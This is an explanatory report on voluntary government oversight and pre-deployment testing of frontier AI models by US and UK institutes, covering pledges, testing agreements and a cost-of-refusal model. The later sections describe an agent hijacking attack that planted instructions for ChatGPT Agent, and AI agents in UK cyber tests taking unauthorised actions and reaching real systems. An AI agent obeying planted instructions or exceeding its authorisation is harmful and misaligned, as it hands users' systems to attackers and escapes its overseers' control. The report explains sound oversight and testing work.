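# Voluntary government oversight of AI developers and when it becomes binding in practice

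## When an optional request becomes hard to refuse

In voluntary government oversight of AI developers, public officials examine AI models and sometimes ask companies to hold them back, though no law obliges the companies to agree. It centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available at the time, made by a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials want to know early whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, so they seek to have models tested before general release, which is called pre-deployment testing. In the United States and Britain, they get this testing mainly by asking for it.

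A company may agree to a government request because it wants the expert help, hopes that cooperation will stave off a stricter law, or fears what the government will do if it refuses. In each case, an outsider sees only that officials asked and the company agreed. How voluntary the agreement was depends largely on what would have happened to the company if it had refused.

### Promises, agreements, requests and rules

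A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires the developer to make. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, signed a White House accord on internal monitoring, outside assessments and board-level review of their models. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) called the accord voluntary and "morally binding".

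A testing agreement is a negotiated document that gives a government body access to a developer's models, often before release. The US Commerce Department announced several with frontier developers in early 2026 (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

An informal request is a request an official makes to a company without citing a legal duty or following a set procedure. In June 2026, the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026). OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to earlier reporting cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026).

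Formal regulation consists of duties set by statute or published rule, with known penalties and a route of appeal. Some of the laws that apply to AI companies predate the technology. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about their AI products, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes.

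Two government bodies carry out much of the testing. The American one, CAISI for short, began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST dates its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that matches the term President Trump told federal agencies to use that September, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The latest renaming barely changed its tasks, as listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* and later on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with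 developers, lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and act as industry's main point of contact in the government. Neither list includes a power to demand a model or to stop its release.

Britain's counterpart, UK AISI, opened as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It is a research organisation inside government. Its own website places it in the science department, while its GOV.UK page lists it under the Cabinet Office. The trade association techUK (2024) noted early on that the institute is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their models. The institute warns that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it cannot publish every result because many contain sensitive material.

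### The cost-of-refusal test

A request is legally optional if no rule punishes refusal. Such a request is still binding in practice if refusing is likely to hurt the company more than complying.

Let C be the company's loss from complying with the request, L its loss if the government acted against it, and p the chance that the government would act after a refusal. The expected loss from refusing is p × L, and the request is binding in practice when p × L is greater than C.

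In a hypothetical case, officials ask a developer to delay a model by 30 days, which would cost it $100 million. The developer thinks that if it refuses, there is a 20% chance of a government order that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.20 × $1 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the cost of waiting, so a company that considers only the money will wait. If the chance of an order were 5%, the expected loss would fall to $50 million, and the same company would release its model on schedule. At 10%, the expected loss from refusing would equal the cost of waiting.

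Officials made the same request under the same law in both versions, and they could have issued the same order. Only the developer's estimate of p changed, and the developer bases its decision on that estimate, whatever the true probability. Officials who don't intend to issue an order can therefore still get a delay from a company that expects one, while even an explicit threat has no effect if the company thinks they are bluffing.

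Estimates of this kind can change quickly, often because of what happens to another company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then pulled its newest models. The White House request to OpenAI became public within two weeks. Gold reported that companies were by then unsure which agency was directing AI policy, since the request had come from the White House and the order from Commerce. A developer that had put its own risk at 5% in early June had reason to raise the figure by the end of the month, even if nobody in government had threatened it. The idea that OpenAI made any such calculation is conjecture.

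Complying may not remove all the risk of an order. If the invented developer would still face a 5% chance of one after waiting its 30 days, waiting reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, which is worth 150 million dollars. Companies also differ in how large a loss they can survive. A start-up that a billion-dollar loss would bankrupt may comply even when the risk is well below the 10% mark, because that mark is based on the average loss and the start-up could not survive the full one.

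The test describes incentives and does not settle what is lawful. *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (Tarullo, 2022) explains that American courts already use "practically binding" for a narrower question, whether an agency's policy has so much force that the agency should have put it through public notice and comment. The courts have separate tests for unlawful coercion, which became important in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

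### Where the leverage comes from

Governments have at least six ways to make refusing a request riskier for a company. Some of the clearest examples come from internet policy, where *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) studies how officials steer companies by threatening to regulate them.

- Purchasing gives officials leverage because a government can cancel its own contracts with a developer and urge other public bodies to do the same.
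- Export controls let officials restrict who may receive a model or the technology behind it.
- Emergency powers, such as those in the US Defense Production Act of 1950, let a president direct private companies in the name of national defence.
- Threatened legislation works on a company's wish to avoid a new law, as when Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet platforms in 2017 to deal with the misuse of their services "or we will".
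- Enforcement discretion lets an agency decide which companies to investigate, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that has broken no rule.
- Reputation suffers when officials criticise a company in public: a day after President Biden said in 2021 that platforms were "killing people" by failing to deal with disinformation, a senior Facebook executive wrote to the Surgeon General looking for a way to de-escalate.

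The leverage can be unrelated to the request. Álvarez Ugarte cites research suggesting that officials who question a platform's handling of content have more success when they also bring up antitrust. For an AI developer, p can therefore include the risk of trouble in a different part of the business.

### Why agreement does not prove pressure

The cost of compliance, C, is net of any benefits the government's request brings the developer. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects government testers to find flaws whose early repair would save it 60 million dollars. The net cost of its 30-day delay falls to 40 million, and it will agree even at a 5% chance of an order. If it expects the testing to save 120 million, it will agree even without the threat of an order.

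Developers of frontier models could plausibly benefit from agreeing to a voluntary request. The draft executive order that Frazier and Rozenshtein analysed would have given the government and selected partners early access to a model so that they could find and patch software vulnerabilities before its release. A developer might welcome that, since customers may hesitate to adopt a model they think will expose them to attack. It might also value goodwill among officials whose approval it will need for something else.

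Companies also cooperate to avoid stricter rules. Álvarez Ugarte gathers evidence of this from many industries, including Swedish textile firms that committed to using less of certain chemicals. In some of the research, companies acted before officials had taken any step towards a rule, because they saw rivals or campaigners organising to ask for one. Companies in such cases are under pressure, but it comes from the prospect of ordinary lawmaking, and few people would call a firm coerced for trying to make a law unnecessary.

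OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a path to a public launch, but Altman's memo said that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". This shows that the company was reluctant, but doesn't settle whether it was coerced. Showing coercion would require evidence of what officials said would follow a refusal, what the company expected, and how the government had treated developers that said no.

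If every developer would be worse off refusing than complying at every major release, voluntary oversight becomes de facto licensing, whatever the motives in any single case. Developers then need official approval in practice, although no law requires a licence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, reportedly raised this concern in May 2026 when he urged Trump not to sign the draft order.

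### The case for governing by threat

Legal scholars were arguing about this style of government well before frontier AI. Most treated it as an abuse or a symptom of broken procedure. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended it for rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still shifting, but thought informal methods were much harder to justify in mature, settled ones.

The threats Wu had in mind were warning letters, official speeches and private meetings in which an agency gives at least some warning that it may act. He argues that an agency facing a new technology can make a rule based on poor information, and that the rule will probably last a long time and spend years in the courts. Or the agency can do nothing, and the industry's habits and business models will become fixed without any public say. He presents a threat as a middle course because it is quick and the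 agency can withdraw it if it turns out to be a mistake. Brito (2014) quotes this reasoning at length in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* in order to attack it.

One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calling. Within a month the company settled, paying 15,000 dollars without admitting wrongdoing. Wu considered this a threat that worked. Brito thought the company had been punished for disobeying a speech, by an agency that courts later found had no authority to make such internet rules.

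Brito also calls Wu's choice between premature rules and inaction a false dilemma, because agencies can hold inquiries and workshops, and can make emergency rules when they must. Wu assumes that an agency may know too little to write a good rule, and Brito replies that it would then know too little to issue a good threat. Wu also plays down the burden of threats by saying that a company may ignore them, though he recommends them because companies change their behaviour in response. Brito's counterexample is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until it resolves the complaints in a warning letter. Because the government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, a drug maker can do little but comply.

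That last objection is the hardest to answer because, under the cost-of-refusal test, a threat works only if refusing would harm the company. Defenders of an effective threat therefore cannot also call it harmless. The charge of a false dilemma is weaker for AI because development moves faster. The FCC opened its formal inquiry into Powell's principles three years after his speech, whereas Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. Brito's point still has some force, though, because officials can use a testing agreement to gather facts about a model without telling the developer what to do with it. A request to hold back a release goes further and specifies the conduct officials want while the facts are still in doubt.

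Whether the GPT-5.6 request was a threat depends on the definition. Wu required some warning of action, and the published accounts mention none. Álvarez Ugarte counts any statement in which officials with regulatory power over a company express, suggest or imply a wish that it change its conduct. The request could qualify under his definition. He treats such threats as a normal early stage of lawmaking and does not consider them wrong in themselves. His main objection is secrecy. When officials work in private, outsiders cannot object, and the officials may ask for things they have no legal power to order.

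He offers some evidence of how much goes unseen. A federal lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media platforms revealed many private exchanges. Of 92 events from 2021 in the trial court's account, 67 were emails, calls or meetings. The number is a rough guide at best, since critics have faulted that account and the Supreme Court found the record lacking. Frazier and Rozenshtein raise a similar concern about AI, quoting the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called government access to models through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless".

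### What bank supervisors learned to do

American banking has the longest record of officials getting what they want through requests. Besides enforcing rules, bank supervisors examine a bank's books, talk continually with its managers and tell them which practices look unsafe, including practices that no rule forbids. Tarullo (2026), who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that most of what supervisors say has no legal force but banks usually follow it anyway.

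Federal leverage over banks was crude at first. From 1863 the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, chartered national banks and could close one that broke the conditions Congress had set. Closing a bank also cut off credit to its town, so the Comptroller often let violations pass. An examiner could demand that a reckless bank change its ways, but the demand was legally enforceable only if the bank had also broken one of those conditions and the Comptroller was willing to close it. In the terms of the test, the penalty for refusing (L) was enormous, but the chance of it being imposed (p) was small.

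Congress later gave the agencies penalties they could use more readily. In 1966 it let them remove certain officials and order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. Routine approvals gave the agencies further leverage. A bank that wants to merge needs its regulator's consent, often quickly, and Tarullo observes that banks may address supervisors' complaints far more diligently around the time of a merger application. Supervisors also rate banks from 1 to 5, and a poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums.

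Complaints about secrecy in bank supervision are almost as old as the modern system. In 1966, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote that the banking agencies relied on "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, published in Banking Perspectives, reprints the passage as still relevant. Tahyar (2019), a lawyer whose firm represents large banks, told the Senate that supervision had grown into a "shadow regulatory system". Tarullo answers that supervision has a firm basis in law, because the banking statutes give supervisors much more to do than enforce rules.

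The officials who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 cannot use that defence, because no statute had given them a continuing mandate to supervise frontier models, with graded penalties and an established practice for using them. The government's best-known recent action against a developer was an export control order severe enough to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models. This left officials in a position closer to that of the Comptroller in the 1860s than to that of a modern bank supervisor.

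## 2023 and 2024: public pledges and the first testing agreements

When officials began to worry about frontier models in 2023, Congress had passed no law on them, so the Biden administration asked the developers for promises. Britain soon did the same. The promises became more specific over the following year, and in August 2024 two companies signed agreements giving a US government body access to their models before release.

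### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work and that a thief could copy, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

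Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version covered only models more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which made the promises relevant to companies well behind the leaders.

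The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance. The closest thing to a sanction was consumer law. An unnamed FTC official told the Washington Post that a company that departed from its commitments might be engaging in a deceptive practice, according to Furchtgott-Roth and Arner's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*. If that reading is right, signing exposed a company to some additional legal risk.

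Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that the signatures were voluntary. They thought it fair to assume that the White House had offered concessions to companies that signed and may have threatened those that held out, though they had no record of a threat. The fact sheets do show milder pressure, since the administration also used them to announce that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. A company could have signed hoping to influence both.

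### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with companies that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records a shared wish to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. It contains no explicit promise by any company to hand over a model.

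In a separate, firmer promise, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the summit to give UK AISI pre-release access to their latest models, according to *Safety first?* by the Ada Lovelace Institute. No British law backed the promise, so if a company failed to give access, UK AISI could do little more than ask again.

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a second summit, held in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed. Besides American developers, they included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

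Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below that level, the company agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

On paper, this was the strongest promise of the period. But the full text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), let each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company could also change its approach later if it published its reasons. The text has no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or ignores its own framework.

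### The August 2024 agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how CAISI would receive its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI would study the models' capabilities and risks, and planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

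*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. A company that stopped cooperating would therefore have faced no legal penalty under them. The memoranda still improved on the earlier pledges in practice, because a named agency that expects a model will notice if it doesn't arrive, whereas it is hard to tell when a company has broken a promise to "share information" with governments.

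Results followed within three months. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the American and British institutes published findings in November on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that they had given Anthropic these findings before the model's release on October 22. The public saw only the American results from the biological tests.

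### The one compulsory duty

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further than any of these promises. It relied on the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require information on three subjects from any company that was developing such a model or had shown an intent to do so:

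- its current and planned training work, including protection against theft or sabotage;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full capacity, but real training runs fall short of full capacity and would take longer.

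On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot. That September, the bureau proposed replacing one-off questions with quarterly reports, as Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) explains. The government still could not veto a release, because under section 4.2 a company that reported an alarming test result had met its duty.

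Critics objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong tool. Mehra (2025) argued in *Executive Orders on AI* that Congress wrote the law to secure supplies of physical goods, and that presidents had mostly used it that way, for example to speed up production of vaccines and ventilators during the pandemic. An order to disclose test results does not increase production. Mehra also thought that the executive order dealt largely with speculative future threats and with problems such as job losses, which have no direct link to national security.

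The Act lets a president demand reports to study industry's capabilities, and Mehra accepts that the order plausibly drew on that clause. Commerce justified its proposal on that basis, saying that defence suppliers would need competitive AI models and that the government had to know where the gaps were. Section 4.2 was also narrower than Mehra's account of the order's aims suggests. Until NIST issued testing guidance, the section required test results only on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and models that could copy themselves. A survey on those subjects seems defensible under the Act, but quarterly red-team reports with no end date look more like permanent supervision, and Mehra's objection is harder to dismiss there.

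President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. This halted the duty to submit safety test results and the proposed quarterly rule, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. CAISI remained, as did the reports agencies had already written. The public knew little about how the confidential exchanges between companies and government had worked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those exchanges changed any company's plans.

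The White House commitments also remained in place. The companies had said they intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, and the revocation made such regulation less likely. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026) that the administration had known "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" and had issued the order for that reason.

### Scoring the companies

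Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs an insider threat programme, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement independently, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

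The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the paper's main count, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. Elsewhere the paper gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which raises the average to 23%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Labelling of AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, but that figure is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of their points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

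Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, both through their August 2024 agreements with CAISI. The other 14 companies had made the same promise, but the researchers found no public evidence that any of them had kept it.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only the commitment on public reporting called for companies to publish evidence of what they did, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their models' weights. The researchers respond that at least one company met each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. High scores may have causes other than the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing, and the researchers suspect that early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better than those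 of later signatories. Without a record of what companies did before signing, nobody can say how much the pledge changed their behavior.

Some promises were so vague that they were almost impossible to break. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta also claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers rejected that claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

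The overall pattern roughly matches what the cost-of-refusal test predicts. No official body checked whether companies kept their promises, and the only possible penalty was an FTC case. The expected loss from neglecting a promise was small, so companies had most reason to keep the promises that required little of them or served their business anyway. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Security work is both expensive and secret, so a company could score zero because it skipped the work or because it didn't disclose it.

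### Early access and late reports

The promise to UK AISI was easier to check, because a company either provides a model before release or doesn't. In late April 2024, almost six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet provided the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, the government replied by praising the new commitments made in Seoul.

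Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The text of the commitments doesn't settle the dispute, because the companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but not by any particular date. The only deadline was for their safety frameworks. The parliamentarians could fairly complain that a safety report is much less useful once people are already using the model, but they were asking for more than the companies had clearly promised.

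UK AISI's access later improved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Five months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which seems to conflict with the reports from 2024. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, while the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex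 argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

One withheld model may not amount to a policy. Days before the Financial Times story appeared, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release. The British government said it was still working closely with Anthropic, and did not criticise the company or announce any consequence.

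## 2024 to May 2026: how a government testing agreement works

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements in 2024, had since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but that count omits Meta.

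Under such an agreement, a developer supplies a model to government testers, who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They report the results privately to the developer, which then decides what to fix and when to release the model. UK AISI works in much the same way and has published far more about its methods.

### Negotiating the terms

A developer can refuse to sign or hold out for different terms. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it signed because tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only bodies like CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies behind them, possess. It announced its agreements with both bodies together. The AI Security Institute confirmed in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* that the UK agreement also covers research into how chatbots deal with people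 in sensitive situations.

Government pressure may also have played a part. Axios noted that, a day before CAISI's announcement, reports emerged that the Trump administration was considering executive action that could include clearance of new models before release. Three large companies probably did not negotiate their agreements in a day, so the reports are unlikely to have prompted the talks, but they did give each company a reason to complete its agreement.

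The public has only summaries of what the companies signed. In a briefing in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed three features of CAISI's memoranda with developers:

- CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release.
- It shares results confidentially, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve the tests.
- The developer waives its terms of service, so that testers can attack the model without breaking the rules for ordinary users.

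These features predate the May announcement, and the renegotiation may have changed the details. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments and leave room to adapt as AI advances. It attributes the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives and to the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, but lists no changes. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the models in classified environments, a stronger claim than NIST's.

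NIST has not explained which models a developer must offer, how long before release it must offer them, how either side can end the arrangement, or what happens if CAISI and a developer disagree about a finding. Jackson reported that the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, and nothing published about the 2026 versions suggests that they are.

Even the summary was briefly hard to find. On May 11, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The announcement is on NIST's website.

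### Choosing a model and making time to test it

UK AISI tries to test models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that training compute can serve as a rough guide to which models those are, though it may miss other risky systems. But the developer knows what it is training and when it plans to launch, and it can withhold a model, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Some developers share more than the next model they plan to release. According to NIST, CAISI's evaluations include state-of-the-art models that had not been released by May 2026.

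The developer also chooses which version is tested. Companies keep adjusting a model until launch, so testers usually work on a checkpoint, a saved copy from one point in its development. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's version of a model card, that it gave both institutes a "representative launch checkpoint". If the final model differs much from the checkpoint, the results may not apply to it. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to gain time, but regards it as an open scientific question how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

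Time is short because a developer may hand over a model just before launch. UK AISI therefore designs its experiments, and even drafts the report, before it receives the model. It calls this preregistration. Its researchers settle the tasks, the scoring and the form of the results in advance, which leaves them less to argue about when the deadline is close. It also planned three tiers of testing:

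| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Adds manual work, new attack strategies and some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing and sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

If the results at one tier are worrying, testers move to the next. A model that causes concern at every tier could need more than a month of testing, and a developer that allows two weeks in effect rules out the most thorough tier. The AI Security Institute described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

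### Access and reduced safeguards

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. The AI Security Institute also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and regularly discuss internal results with the developer's evaluators.

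A developer can withhold any of these unless it has agreed otherwise. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave each institute a second checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts worked with the launch version and switched to the second checkpoint when the launch version refused a request.

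Testing such models can be dangerous. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 actions it had not authorised. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, though the institute found no resulting harm. Testers therefore need strong containment as well as deep access.

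The institutes also hold developers' secrets. To protect them, UK AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and restricts information to named groups of staff who need it.

### Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks

Cyber tests are the easiest to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out every step of an attack.

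GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level challenges when it had five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so the ranges overlap and the improvement could partly be chance. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

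The test range lacked many features of real networks, including defensive tools, so UK AISI concluded from the second result only that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. But scores were still rising when the model reached the institute's limits on how much text it could process per attempt, so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better.

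Biological and chemical risks are harder to measure because testers can't safely ask a model to help make a weapon and then check whether the weapon works. Instead, they set questions that another model grades against experts' marking schemes, and they have specialists probe the model in conversation. They can also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless but related task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. UK AISI finds these studies useful for deciding which test scores should cause concern, but they are slow and need careful design.

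The testers generally choose these methods. UK AISI keeps the details confidential to prevent manipulation, as techUK notes. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to handle them well without making it any safer. For the same reason, the institute has sought guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

CAISI can call on other parts of the American government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Their specialists develop tests together,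 assess national security risks and join attempts to break models' safeguards. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

Classified testing lets these specialists use knowledge they could not put in an ordinary test. Realistic tests of a weapons risk often require sensitive details about how someone would cause the harm. But a developer may not be able to see everything the testers learn. The AI Security Institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security.

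One of the taskforce's goals is to pass the safety testers' findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to NIST's briefing. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off is therefore also giving security agencies an early view of what the model can do. NIST has not described any limits on how those agencies may use that information.

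By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that testing had become routine. But the total includes evaluations done both before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or say how many evaluations led to changes.

### Reporting flaws and fixing them

Testers report to the developer first and may also share results with an allied institute. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch in June 2024 and passed the results to its American counterpart, as Alder reported for FedScoop. The developer decides which findings to act on. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements".

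A CAISI test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 led to a quick repair. ChatGPT Agent browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had given the centre early access to it, and CAISI later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that it first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions where an AI agent will read and obey them. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

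OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This is good evidence that testers and a willing developer can work fast. But early access had not been enough to find the flaws before the product went on sale.

### Three months of attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

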